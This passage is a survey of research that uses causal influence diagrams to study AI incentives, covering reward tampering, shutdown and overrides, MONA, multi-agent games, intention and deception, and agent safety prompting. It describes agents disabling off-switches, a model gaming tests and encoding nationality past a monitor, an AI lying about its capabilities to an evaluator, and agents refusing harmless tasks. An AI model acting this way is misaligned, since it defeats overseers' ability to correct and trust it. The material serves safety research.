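In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. Another program, the reward function, usually computes the reward from sensor readings. Both the reward function and the sensors are part of the world in which the agent acts. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) uses causal influence diagrams to study agents that could interfere with the reward function or the sensors.

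In their main example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid. Its user wants diamonds in the goal area. The reward function has one setting for diamonds and one for rocks, each of which can be +1 or −1. At first it wrongly rewards rocks instead of diamonds, but the user corrects it if the agent passes her. The agent can also flip either setting by standing on a certain tile. An ordinary agent does best by setting both to +1 and collecting everything. The diagram contains an intended path and an unwanted one:

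Action → State → Reward

Action → Reward function → Reward

One remedy is for the agent to judge all future states by its current reward function. At time *k*, it maximises Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ) instead of Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state at time *t* and Θₜ the reward function's settings at that time. Changing the settings now adds nothing directly to the total. However, a longer path remains:

Action → Later reward function → Later action → State → Reward

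The later reward function guides the agent's later actions, so the agent can gain by keeping its present function in place. In the example, it avoids the user and goes on collecting rocks. The designers can remove this path too by having the agent plan as if all its later actions would serve its present reward function. The agent then has no reason to avoid the user. The user corrects the settings, and the agent collects diamonds.

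An agent designed this way also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidental damage or to find out what its user wants. The argument depends on the assumption that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If others could read the function, the agent might rewrite the function to persuade them that it would cooperate.

Many reward functions are themselves trained on people's feedback, which an agent may be able to influence:

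Action → Feedback → Reward function → Reward

Here the remedy is to base the reward on what the user intends, which the agent cannot change, and to treat feedback only as evidence of that intention. The agent can then gain from influencing the feedback only by making it more informative. In the example, it goes straight to the user and then collects diamonds. But an incentive to gather information can also be dangerous. It could lead the agent to interrogate its user by force, for instance. The designers must also specify how feedback relates to intentions, since the agent never observes the intended reward and so cannot learn the relationship itself. If they specify this wrongly, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction.

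They can avoid specifying that relationship by using the reward function that would have resulted if the agent had followed a fixed, safe policy, such as going to the user and staying there. The agent then has to predict what the user would have done under that policy. It may ignore a correction the user actually makes if she would not have made it under the safe policy.

An agent can also leave the reward function alone and falsify its input. In another version of the grid, the agent can in effect tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera lens, and the reward function counts them as real:

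Action → Camera → Observation → Reward

Everitt and colleagues consider Bill Hibbard's proposal to compute the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its latest observation. These beliefs summarise everything the agent has seen and done, so they can account for the pictures on the lens. But the reward function must interpret them correctly. One version of the agent's predictive model might represent 90% confidence in a state as (0.9, 0.1) and a later version might represent it as (0.1, 0.9), in which case an unchanged reward function would encourage the opposite behaviour. The agent may also gain by preserving its present predictive model, so the designers again have to make the agent plan as if its later actions would rely on that model. Even then, the remedy works only if the observations sometimes reveal whether the agent has done the task.

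Researchers had proposed most of these remedies without using diagrams. In a later summary, Everitt and colleagues observe that current reward functions, learning from feedback and rewards based on beliefs all work by cutting causal links. The diagrams showed why the remedies work and which assumptions they need. But the results are arguments about ideal agents rather than experiments, and none of the remedies helps a designer who has chosen the wrong reward.

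### Overridden actions

A supervisor may stop a program or replace its chosen action with a safer one. Evolutionary search accounts for this possibility, but Q-learning does not. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) also covers Sarsa, an algorithm related to Q-learning.

Sarsa estimates an action's value partly from the next action under the program's current policy. Langlois and Everitt distinguish two versions. "Virtual Sarsa" uses the action the policy selects, even if someone overrides it. "Empirical Sarsa" uses the action the program actually carries out, so it assigns a lower value to situations in which overrides reduce the reward. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and virtual Sarsa, given enough exploration, learn the policy that would be best if nobody interfered.

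They then trained programs in two small simulated worlds, with 15 runs for each algorithm. In the first, a supervisor might stop the program before it reached its goal, unless the program had disabled its off-switch. In the second, the program could drink whisky on the way to its goal. Drinking it earned a small reward but made many of the program's later actions random.

| Algorithm | Disables the off-switch | Drinks the whisky |
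|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | No | Yes |
| Virtual Sarsa | No | Yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | Yes | No |
| Evolutionary search | Yes | No |

No algorithm both left the switch alone and avoided the whisky. The supervisor and the whisky affect training in the same way, by making the program's actions differ from the ones it chose, so an algorithm that ignores one also ignores the other. Designers can separate the two by recording the action the program chose while drunk and treating the stumbling as part of the environment. Q-learning would then learn to avoid the whisky and still ignore the supervisor.

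Programs that ignore overrides can earn less reward. In a third simulated world, the programs trained by Q-learning and virtual Sarsa tried to exploit a flaw in the reward, and a supervisor repeatedly stopped them. Langlois and Everitt say these two were still arguably the best of the four, because their behaviour made the flaw obvious.

### What safe shutdown requires

An agent that does not resist shutdown can still be dangerous if its user has no idea that she should shut it down. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, ask what an agent's design must guarantee for shutdown to protect her. Their diagram contains this path:

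Early action → Request → Later action → Shutdown → User's utility

One example is a future chatbot whose developers reward it for the time people spend talking to it. It could steer the conversation so that the user never asks it to stop, or it could open a new chat window after she asks.

Let H = 0 mean that she requests shutdown, S = 0 that the system and any other agents it has created shut down, and U her utility, with 0 as a neutral level. Carey and Everitt require three things:

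- Obedience: the system always shuts down on request, so P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that she requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, it would give her a higher expected utility than letting the agent continue.
- Caution: shutting down would leave her no worse off than the neutral level on average, so E[U_{S=0}] ≥ 0.

Together these guarantee that E[U] ≥ 0. Whenever shutdown would be better, a vigilant user requests it and an obedient system complies. Otherwise, letting the system continue is at least as good. The user therefore does at least as well as if the system always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down would be acceptable. Without caution, a system could make itself so indispensable that the user would be right to leave it running.

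The guarantee does not rule out all manipulation. An agent could cure cancer and also manipulate the user into giving it more computing power, as long as the overall result was good for her.

Carey and Everitt use these conditions to assess earlier proposals. Utility indifference gives the agent a compensating reward when someone asks it to shut down, so that it gains nothing by encouraging or preventing the request. But before any request, the agent then pursues its normal task as if none could come, so it may create other agents that nobody can shut down.

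Causal indifference corrects this by making the agent plan for both cases. It maximises

E[Rᴺ | do(H = 1)] + E[Rˢ | do(H = 0)]

where Rᴺ is the reward for its normal task and Rˢ the reward for shutting down. This is a path-specific objective, since it removes the agent's early influence on the request from the calculation. The agent has a reason to stay ready for shutdown, but no reason to tell the user things that would lead her to request it. Causal indifference therefore does not guarantee vigilance.

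Another approach is to build an agent that learns what the user wants and shuts down whenever that would be best for her, whether or not she asks. Carey and Everitt show that this can give good results without leaving her in control. In their example, a chatbot could manipulate her into requesting the opposite of what she needs and then do the opposite of what she requests. It would shut down at the right times, but it would fail her if she came to care about being obeyed.

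Carey and Everitt also give an algorithm that maximises the agent's reward subject to all three conditions, and it is certain to meet them if any policy can. However, checking vigilance and caution requires the user's true utility function. Designers who had that could build an agent to maximise it, and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as having AI advisers debate a plan or favouring actions with small or reversible effects. It is not known whether these come close enough to the strict conditions.

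### Training on one step at a time

Google DeepMind researchers have since applied a similar idea to language models. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) addresses programs that earn a high reward through a series of steps their designers would not want. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the rewards that follow it. The paper's method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, credits each action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's approval, which is a judgement of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task.

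The diagram for ordinary training contains paths of the form

Action → State → Later state → Later reward

Under MONA, later rewards are no longer utility nodes for the present action, so these paths no longer lead to a utility. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the agent has no instrumental control incentive on later states or rewards. They also state as a theorem that ordinary training does produce such incentives, but the path test they use can show only that the diagram permits them. In the diagram, the action can still affect the overseer's approval, so an agent may have an incentive to make a bad action look good.

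This work uses diagrams only to explain why the method should help and to give a short proof. The experiments test the training itself. In two of them, the researchers trained Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, with the same rewards under both methods.

In the first experiment, the model wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another copy of the model rated whether the tests were valid and correct, but not whether they covered the problem. After about 500 training steps, the model trained the ordinary way was writing trivial tests. For a sorting problem, it repeated one test ten times, using a list already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The model trained with MONA wrote code that sorted the list. Over ten runs per method, models trained with MONA earned less training reward but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

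The second experiment concerned loan applications. The model summarised each application, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model then accepted or rejected the applicant using only the summary, gaining 1 point for a correct decision and losing 1 for a wrong one. The researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The best average score without using nationality was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

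The researchers ran each method five times. MONA scored roughly 0.4, and ordinary training scored higher. Both kept the monitor's penalties below 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinarily trained model's score dropped sharply, while MONA's barely changed. The ordinarily trained model had learned to describe English applicants more negatively than otherwise identical Welsh ones, and to use that tone in its decision.

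The third experiment used a grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned a reward of 1 for each box it pushed into the hole, but the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. Ordinary training taught the agent to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. MONA, with approval based on the intended behaviour, taught it to push in only one. MONA also corrected an agent that had started out blocking the camera every time.

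The researchers designed these tasks to reward cheating, so the results do not show how often MONA would help elsewhere. They also ran an experiment, left out of the main results, in which they expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude in auctions. The training did not produce stable collusion, so there was none for MONA to prevent.

The loan experiment also showed how the unwanted path can return. The researchers replaced the overseer's approval with a score for the decision that a separate, fixed copy of the model made after reading the summary. The model in training again learned to convey nationality through its tone, even with MONA. Its reward now depended on what happened after it wrote the summary:

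Summary → Fixed model's decision → Approval

Approval must therefore reflect whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not how it turns out. As a result, the agent will not learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. The method also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, for example, the model could still write code that recognises each test and returns the expected answer.

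## Diagrams with several decision-makers

An ordinary influence diagram has one decision-maker and represents everyone else's choices as chance nodes. This works only if the others would behave the same way whatever policy the decision-maker followed.

Suppose the drilling company's site lies across a river, and the company can drill only if a local firm first builds a bridge. The bridge costs the firm 4, and the firm collects 6 in tolls if the company drills and nothing otherwise. The company's earnings of 100 or −50 are net of tolls. The analyst cannot assign a probability to the firm building the bridge until she knows how often the company would drill, so the diagram needs separate decision and utility nodes for the firm.

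### Nodes with owners

Koller and Milch (2001) developed multi-agent influence diagrams in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games*, and later published a journal article with the same title (Koller and Milch, 2003). Each decision node and each utility node in these diagrams belongs to one agent, while chance nodes belong to no agent. Each agent tries to maximise the expected sum of its own utility nodes.

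In the bridge example, Bridge and Tolls belong to the firm, and Drill and Earnings belong to the company. An information link runs from Bridge to Drill, because the company can see whether there is a bridge. Arrows also run from both decisions to both utility nodes.

There is no longer a single best policy, because what is best for one agent depends on what the others do. Koller and Milch look instead for a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no agent could do better by changing only its own. In symbols, for every agent *a* and every alternative policy π′ₐ,

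EUₐ(πₐ, π₋ₐ) ≥ EUₐ(π′ₐ, π₋ₐ)

where π₋ₐ stands for the other agents' policies.

Suppose first that there is no seismic report. Drilling then earns the company 10 on average, so it drills whenever there is a bridge. The firm builds one and makes 6 − 4 = 2. These policies are a Nash equilibrium, but there is another. If the company's policy is never to drill, the firm does best not to build, and without a bridge the company loses nothing by having that policy. The second equilibrium depends on a threat that the company would not carry out, since it would drill if it found a bridge. Game theorists exclude such threats by requiring subgame perfection, which means that the policies must be an equilibrium in every part of the game that could stand alone as a game.

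### Which choices depend on which

A decision rule is an agent's policy for one decision. Koller and Milch say that decision *D* relies on decision *D′* if the best rule for *D* can change when only the rule for *D′* changes. They also give a graphical test for this, called s-reachability. The analyst adds an extra parent R′ to *D′*, standing for the rule in use there, and then checks whether

R′ ⊥ U_D | Pa(D) ∪ {D}

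Here U_D is the set of utility nodes that are downstream of *D* and belong to the same agent. If d-separation holds, *D* does not rely on *D′*, whatever the probabilities and utilities are. If it fails, *D* relies on *D′* for some choice of probabilities and utilities.

The company can see the bridge, so it does not need to know how the firm decides, but the firm needs to know when the company would drill. The analyst can therefore solve Drill first and then Bridge.

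An agent who sees another agent's choice may still need to know the rule behind it. In one of Koller and Milch's examples, a player looks at a card and decides whether to bet. A second player sees the bet but not the card. She can't work out what the bet reveals about the card without knowing the first player's rule for betting.

Their main example has three decisions. Alice is thinking of building a patio, which would be worth more to her if her neighbour Bob's tree did not block the view of the ocean. She can poison the tree. Bob cannot tell whether she has done so, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick, and he can pay for a tree doctor, who makes it less likely to die in the winter. Alice then decides whether to build the patio, knowing whether a doctor came but unable to observe the tree's health.

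Bob's decision doesn't rely on either of Alice's. Once he knows whether the tree is sick, knowing about the poison doesn't help him predict whether it will die, and the patio does not affect him. Alice's decision about the patio relies on Bob's rule, because she has to know when he calls a doctor to judge what a visit implies about the tree. Her decision about the poison relies on both later rules. The analyst therefore solves Bob's decision first, then the patio decision, and finally the poison decision. Each step is an ordinary influence diagram because only one decision is open.

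A game tree, which is a decision tree with several players, would have only 16 tips for this problem. The saving is much larger in Koller and Milch's other example, in which workers are building a road from north to south past plots on both sides, each with its own owner. Each owner sees what the owners immediately to the north have built, but not what the owner across the road will build. Owners who face each other rely on each other's rules, so the analyst must solve their two decisions together, as a small game. She starts with the pair at the southern end and works north.

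With three types of building and three types of land, the game tree for four agents has 3⁸ = 6,561 leaves. For 34 agents it has 3⁶⁸, or about 3 × 10³². Koller and Milch solved the 34-agent game in under an hour and a half. Their algorithm's running time grew only polynomially with the number of plots.

The method saves no work when every decision relies on every other, because the analyst then has to solve the whole game at once. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) also exploits the structure within each group of mutually dependent decisions. A diagram can also be much larger than the tree if different choices lead to very different later decisions, as in the reactor problem.

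### When information hurts

With its free seismic report and a bridge in place, the company would drill only if the report were positive, which happens half the time. The firm would expect 0.5 × 6 = 3 in tolls, less than the cost of the bridge, so it would not build.

| Situation | Company's rule if there is a bridge | Bridge built? | Firm's profit | Company's earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No report | Always drill | Yes | 2 | 10 |
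| Report, and the firm knows about it | Drill after a positive report | No | 0 | 0 |
| Report, but the firm does not know | Drill after a positive report | Yes | −1 | 23 |

The report was worth 13 to the company when the company decided alone, but now costs it 10. This cannot happen to a single decision-maker, who can always ignore free information. The company would promise to ignore the report, but the firm has no reason to believe that promise, because once the bridge exists, drilling after a negative report loses 26 on average.

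In a deterrence game in Vonk, Gonzalez Soto and Kononova (2025), *Graphical Models for Decision-Making*, an adversary can likewise be worse off for seeing its opponent's choice. A defender decides whether to commit to retaliation, and an adversary decides whether to attack. If the defender retaliates after an attack, each loses 1,000. If they choose at the same time, there is an equilibrium in which the adversary attacks an uncommitted defender and gains 1, and another in which the defender commits and the adversary backs down and loses 1. If the adversary sees the defender's choice first, the defender commits and the adversary backs down, so the adversary no longer has a chance of gaining 1.

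### Causal games

To predict the effect of an intervention on a game, an analyst needs a diagram whose arrows represent causal relationships. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal game as a multi-agent influence diagram whose arrows are causal whatever policies the agents adopt. A structural causal game also has functions and random terms, like a structural causal influence model, so an analyst can use it to answer counterfactual questions.

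The effect of an intervention depends on whether the agents know about it when they choose their policies. Suppose a regulator orders the company to drill at every site it can reach, whatever the report shows. If the order comes after both agents have chosen their policies, there is no bridge, so nothing changes. If it comes before, the firm expects a profit of 2 and builds the bridge, and the company earns 10 instead of 0. Hammond and colleagues call the first kind of intervention post-policy and the second pre-policy. Response incentives concern post-policy changes.

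To represent pre-policy changes, Hammond and colleagues add a "mechanism" node as a parent of each node. The mechanism is the decision rule for a decision node and the table of probabilities or utilities for a chance or utility node. An arrow from one mechanism to a decision rule means that the agent might choose a different rule if that mechanism changed. In the bridge example, an arrow runs from the company's rule to the firm's rule, but none runs back. Arrows also run from the tables for Oil and Report to both rules. *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2021) had already extended Koller and Milch's test to chance and utility nodes, so the analyst can use the original graph to work out which of these arrows to draw.

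Arrows between mechanisms can form cycles, and a game may then have several equilibria. In Hammond and colleagues' example, a worker is either hard-working or lazy and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated system then decides whether to hire him, based only on whether he went. Getting the job raises his payoff by 5, while going to university lowers it by 1 if he is hard-working and by 2 if he is lazy. The firm gains 3 by hiring a hard worker, loses 2 by hiring a lazy one and loses 1 by rejecting a hard worker.

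If half of all workers are hard-working, the firm does better hiring everyone than hiring nobody. In one equilibrium, no worker goes to university and the firm hires them all. In another, every worker goes and the firm hires only graduates. A worker who skipped university would be hired in the first equilibrium but not in the second. The effect of education on hiring therefore depends on the equilibrium, so Hammond and colleagues ask whether a causal claim holds in every equilibrium or only in some.

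### Finding the agents in a system

The analyst must also decide which parts of a system are agents, which can be difficult with learning programs. An actor-critic learner, for example, has a critic that estimates the reward each possible action would bring and an actor that chooses the action with the highest estimate. Training rewards the critic for estimates that match the actual rewards. Together, the actor and critic learn to bring about states that produce a high reward.

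Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, discuss a diagram of this system with the critic as the only agent. Neither the state nor the reward lies on a directed path from the critic's estimates to its utility, so the single-agent test finds no instrumental control incentive on either. Yet the actor's choices influence both, so it behaves as if it had such an incentive. The paper credits this objection to Christiano, and Carey describes a similar point Christiano made about Q-learning.

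*Discovering Agents* starts by defining an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

They illustrate the test with a mouse that can go left or right on ice. It ends up where it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so a mouse that goes right finds it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, and the mouse has time to learn this, it will go left. The mouse will also change direction if they make the ice so slippery that it usually ends up on the side it didn't choose.

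The mouse adapts to both changes, but only the cheese is its goal. To show this, the experimenters make finding the cheese independent of the mouse's position. The mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, because the ice mattered only for reaching the cheese.

Kenton and colleagues turn this reasoning into an algorithm:

1. For each pair of nodes, including mechanisms, hold all the others fixed, vary one and see whether the other changes. If it does, draw an arrow.
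2. For each arrow between mechanisms, check whether the second still adapts to the first when the first node no longer affects anything downstream, and whether it stops adapting when its own node no longer affects anything downstream. If both are true, mark the arrow.
3. Treat a node as a decision if a marked arrow runs into its mechanism, and as a utility if a marked arrow runs out of it. Assign decisions and utilities connected by marked arrows to the same agent.

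They proved that the algorithm recovers the correct diagram if, among other assumptions, every agent responds optimally to every intervention.

The algorithm finds two agents in the actor-critic learner. The critic adapts if actions begin to affect the state differently, while the actor adapts only when the critic's estimates change. The single-agent incentive test does not apply to this diagram, and Kenton and colleagues say researchers would need a new concept for influence that two agents exert jointly. They also draw a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic, which they consider equally accurate. Its one agent has an instrumental control incentive on both the state and the reward.

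Their analysis also raises a problem for the redesigned recommender, which is meant to score the provocative post at 0.4. If the designers train the scoring model on past clicks, it will learn a score of 0.8, the click rate among users whom the post has already polarised. The program will then show the provocative post, even though the diagram has no path from the post through the later opinion to the utility.

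In the mechanised diagram, an arrow runs from the way opinions change to the scoring model, and another from the scoring model to the program's rule. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graphical incentive tests are reliable only if no arrows run into the mechanisms of non-decision nodes. This restriction is serious because designers often learn reward models from data about the people the program affects.

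### Objections to the test

Whether a system counts as an agent can depend on how broadly someone defines the system. A thermostat will not adapt if an engineer turns the heater into a cooler, so it is not an agent. A thermostat together with its designers would adapt, because the designers would redesign it. Likewise, a trained program with a fixed policy usually does not count as an agent, but the training process that produced it does. Kenton and colleagues accept this and think simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

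The algorithm's output also depends on which variables the analyst includes. If she leaves out the real utility node, the algorithm labels its parents as utilities instead. Two of Kenton and colleagues' examples break the assumptions and produce wrong answers. In one, a person and a robot share a utility, and the algorithm merges them into one agent. In the other, an agent's decision affects its utility only by changing another agent's decision rule, and the algorithm misses the decision.

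*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) adds that the algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example if the analyst draws the mechanisms as separate variables, but not if she includes the same information in an ordinary causal model. It also objects that the algorithm requires the variables to include the agents' utilities and gives only a yes-or-no answer, although agency seems to come in degrees. The paper proposes a continuous measure.

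These objections weaken the idea that experiments alone can reveal the agents in a system. An analyst still has to choose the variables and find a way to change each mechanism while giving the system a chance to adapt.

### Intention and deception

Once an analyst has identified the agents, she can ask what they intend. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward and colleagues, 2024) builds on Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definitions of intention, which use causal models. Its basic idea is that an agent intends the outcomes that give it a reason to choose its policy, so if those outcomes were guaranteed, another policy would serve the agent just as well. Suppose Alice poisons a tree and Bob pays for a tree doctor. Alice would have no reason to poison the tree if it were certain to die anyway, so she intends its death. She would still have a reason to poison it if Bob were certain to pay for the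 doctor, so she does not intend that expense, even if she foresees it.

Ward and colleagues aim to identify the specific outcomes an agent intends, not just the variables it intends to influence. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner had also defined intending an outcome, but their definition ties intention to the best possible result of the agent's policy. In Ward and colleagues' counterexample, a recommendation algorithm does best if its user falls asleep, but it cannot influence whether she does. The earlier definition implies that the algorithm intends her to watch only in the case where she falls asleep.

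In 2023, Ward and colleagues used structural causal games to define deception as intentionally causing another agent to believe something false that the deceiver does not believe. If Bob wrongly concludes that his tree fell ill naturally, Alice has deceived him only if she meant to cause that belief, and not if it was a side effect of something she did only for the view.

### Agents who forget

Koller and Milch's method assumes no forgetting. Limited-memory diagrams drop this assumption for one decision-maker, but dropping it in a game can mean that no equilibrium of the usual kind exists.

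In an invented example, an agent chooses left or right twice and forgets its first choice before making the second. It wins if its two choices match each other and differ from an opponent's single choice. If the agent tosses a fresh coin each time, its choices often fail to match, so it prefers to choose the same side both times. The opponent's best reply is to choose that side too, which gives the agent a reason to switch, so no pair of policies is stable.

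The difficulty disappears if the agent can toss one coin in advance and use the result for both choices. If the opponent also chooses at random, the agent wins half the time and neither can do better. Game theorists call a policy that randomises once in advance a mixed policy, and one that randomises separately at each decision a behavioural policy. *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (2023) finds that forgetful agents may have no equilibrium in behavioural policies, and considers instead mixed policies and correlated equilibria, in which agents coordinate using a shared random signal.

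A behavioural equilibrium can exist without perfect memory. Hammond and colleagues cite a weaker condition, sufficient recall, which requires that no agent's own decisions rely on one another in a cycle. The forgetful agent fails it, because the best rule for each of its choices depends on the rule for the other. In *Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study how hard it is to compute equilibria when agents forget. Their examples include teams whose members can barely communicate, because such a team faces the same problem as one agent with a poor memory.

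Benthall and Lujan (2026) make memory part of the model in *The Design and Composition of Structural Causal Decision Processes*. An agent can choose how much to remember, but remembering reduces its utility, so forgetting may be the sensible choice. Their models can also leave some starting values unspecified, so an analyst can join one model to another that supplies those values.

For example, a consumer decides how much to spend this year and next, and her savings connect the two years. The analyst can solve next year's problem for each level of savings and then use the results to solve this year's. With 1,000 possible policies for each year and 10 levels of savings, the analyst evaluates 10 × 1,000 + 1,000 = 11,000 cases instead of a million. If spending more this year makes the consumer harder to please next year, the analyst must solve next year's problem for each combination of savings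 and past spending. Benthall and Lujan use Koller and Milch's idea of reliance to show when a problem can safely be divided in this way. So far their models have only one agent, and Benthall and Lujan leave games to future work.

### Agents who disagree about the game

All the games so far assume that the agents know the diagram and know that the others know it. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) drop this assumption in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*. Each agent has its own diagram of the game and beliefs about the other agents' diagrams, about their beliefs about its diagram, and so on.

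In their example, a person evaluates an AI system whose capabilities are high with probability 0.1 and low otherwise. The system reports its capabilities, and the evaluator decides whether to deploy it. She can observe its capabilities directly and is testing its honesty. She gains 1 by deploying an honest system and loses 5 by deploying a dishonest one. The system gains 1 if she deploys it and loses 1 if she does not.

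The system wrongly believes that she is testing for dangerous capabilities and can learn about them only from its report. It therefore always reports low capabilities. When its capabilities are high, she sees that it is lying and refuses to deploy it. The system earns 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 on average, but would have earned 1 by reporting honestly. By Ward and colleagues' definition, it has tried to deceive her and failed, because she never acquires a false belief.

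The system and the evaluator each have a policy that makes sense in their own diagram, but the two policies together are not a Nash equilibrium in either diagram. Foxabbott and colleagues prove that Nash equilibria still exist in their wider framework, but they consider them unrealistic when agents have inconsistent beliefs. They propose cutting off the chain of beliefs about beliefs at a finite depth. The analyst finds the best responses at the deepest level and then works upward, with each agent responding to what it expects the others to do.

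Vonk and colleagues apply a related idea, the causal Bayesian game, to agents who are unsure what causes what. The agents agree on a list of possible diagrams but may assign them different probabilities. In one example, a defender thinks there is an even chance that the attacker knows how well the defender can retaliate. An analyst would have to elicit several diagrams, each agent's beliefs about them, and each agent's beliefs about the other agents' beliefs. Vonk and colleagues warn that the calculations may be too complex for practical use, and note that even ordinary causal games have had few applications.

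## Causal influence diagrams and language-model agents

The designers of a recommender choose what to reward, so an analyst can copy the utility node from their specification. This is harder for a language-model agent, a program in which a language model chooses actions such as running code or sending messages. Its developers train the model on text, people's ratings and many kinds of task, and a user then describes a goal in a sentence or two. Nobody has written down a utility node that covers all of this. Researchers have still used causal influence diagrams with these agents, both as an aid for the agent to consult and to describe the agent's goals.

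### A diagram for the agent to consult

In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (July 2025), Hahm, Jin and colleagues had language models draw causal influence diagrams of their own tasks. The model first receives the user's instruction and a list of the actions it can take. It then builds the diagram by calling functions that add nodes and arrows, while a checking function reports errors such as cycles. The model labels each utility node as relating to either helpfulness or safety.

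The software then turns the diagram into text and puts it at the start of the prompt. Before acting, the model has to find the node that matches its current stage and reason about how to act more safely and helpfully. After acting, it can revise the diagram to include what it observed. The text includes names and descriptions of the nodes and arrows but no probability tables, so the model reasons in words rather than calculating an expected utility.

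In one test, a user asked the agent to share her most recent text message, which contained a verification code. GPT-4o's diagram had a utility node called "Privacy Violation", and the model asked for her consent before sharing it. With an ordinary safety prompt, the same model said that it should not share sensitive information but then shared the message.

The largest test was RedCode-Exec, a set of 4,050 cases in which the agent receives harmful code to run or a request to write some. The models refused this share of the cases:

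| Model | Basic prompt | Safety prompt | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17.8% | 30.8% | 46.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 10.9% | 26.0% | 48.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.1% | 42.3% | 50.7% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 11.3% | 22.3% | 34.8% |

Even with the diagram, GPT-4o ran harmful code to its intended effect in 41.8% of cases, compared with 54.2% with the safety prompt.

On MobileSafetyBench, where agents operate a simulated Android phone, GPT-4o with the diagram refused 80% of the high-risk tasks, 54 percentage points more than with the safety prompt. When it could not revise its diagram, it refused only 37%. Revision matters here because some dangers appear only partway through a task. For example, a user asks the agent to follow a friend's suggestion, and the friend's messages turn out to be about planning a theft. On RedCode-Exec, the danger is in the code from the start, and revision made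 almost no difference.

The diagram also made the agents less helpful. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed up to 14% fewer of the low-risk phone tasks, mainly because they asked for permission before reading messages. On AgentHarm, a set of openly harmful requests such as drug dealing and fraud, Hahm and colleagues describe the gain over the safety prompt as limited, since agents given only the safety prompt already refused at high rates. The agents also refused some of AgentHarm's harmless comparison requests, such as buying distilled water on the dark web. Each action cost about three times as much with the diagram.

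A model's weaknesses also affect the diagrams it draws. Ten phone tasks had malicious instructions hidden in a message or post. GPT-4o resisted seven attacks with the diagram and one without it, but Qwen resisted three either way. Gemini and Qwen sometimes added incorrect nodes to their diagrams in response to the malicious text.

All four models date from 2024, so it is unclear whether current models would gain as much. The comparison also does not separate the effect of the arrows from the effect of extra deliberation. A fairer test would give the model as much time to list possible consequences without a graph. The utility nodes in these diagrams list what the model should consider. They are not evidence of its objectives, so an analyst cannot predict its behaviour by applying the incentive tests to them.

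### Measuring goal-directedness

If an agent's utility node is unknown, an analyst can look for the utility function that best predicts its behaviour. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* bases a numerical measure on this idea, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict its behaviour.

Suppose a mouse sees cheese on its left or right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The analyst proposes a utility of 1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it. She doesn't assume that the mouse is perfect, so she considers a range of policies:

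π_β(d | s) = exp(β × E[U | d, s]) / Σ_d′ exp(β × E[U | d′, s])

Here *s* is what the mouse observes and *d* is its choice. If β is 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the policy picks the best option more reliably. The mouse's goal-directedness is the predictive accuracy of the best-fitting policy minus that of random guessing among its *k* options:

MEG_U(π) = max_β E_π[log π_β(d | s) − log(1/k)]

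The best fit for this mouse is β = log 2, which predicts that it will go towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The average log probability of its choices is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log 0.5 = −0.69 for guessing. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would get the same score, because β can be negative.

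The analyst can also search over many utility functions and take the highest score. This helps if she suspects that a recommender is trying to influence its users' preferences but does not know in which direction. An agent always scores zero for a quantity that its decisions cannot affect.

A quantity can have a high score even when there is no instrumental control incentive on it. The simpler recommender always shows the provocative post, so the hypothesis that it maximises polarisation predicts its choices perfectly and scores 0.69. The score is the same if polarisation is only a side effect that brings no extra clicks.

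The two ideas are more closely related when the agent affects its target only through some intermediate quantities. If those quantities d-separate the decision from the target, the agent's score for them is at least as high as its score for the target. The recommender does not meet this condition, because the post also affects clicks directly.

Choosing which variables to measure goal-directedness towards is a particular problem for language models. Any deterministic policy gets the maximum score for goal-directedness towards its own actions if the analyst allows a utility function that rewards exactly those actions. A language model's actions are the text it writes, so measuring its goal-directedness towards that text would reveal very little.

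### Tests on language models

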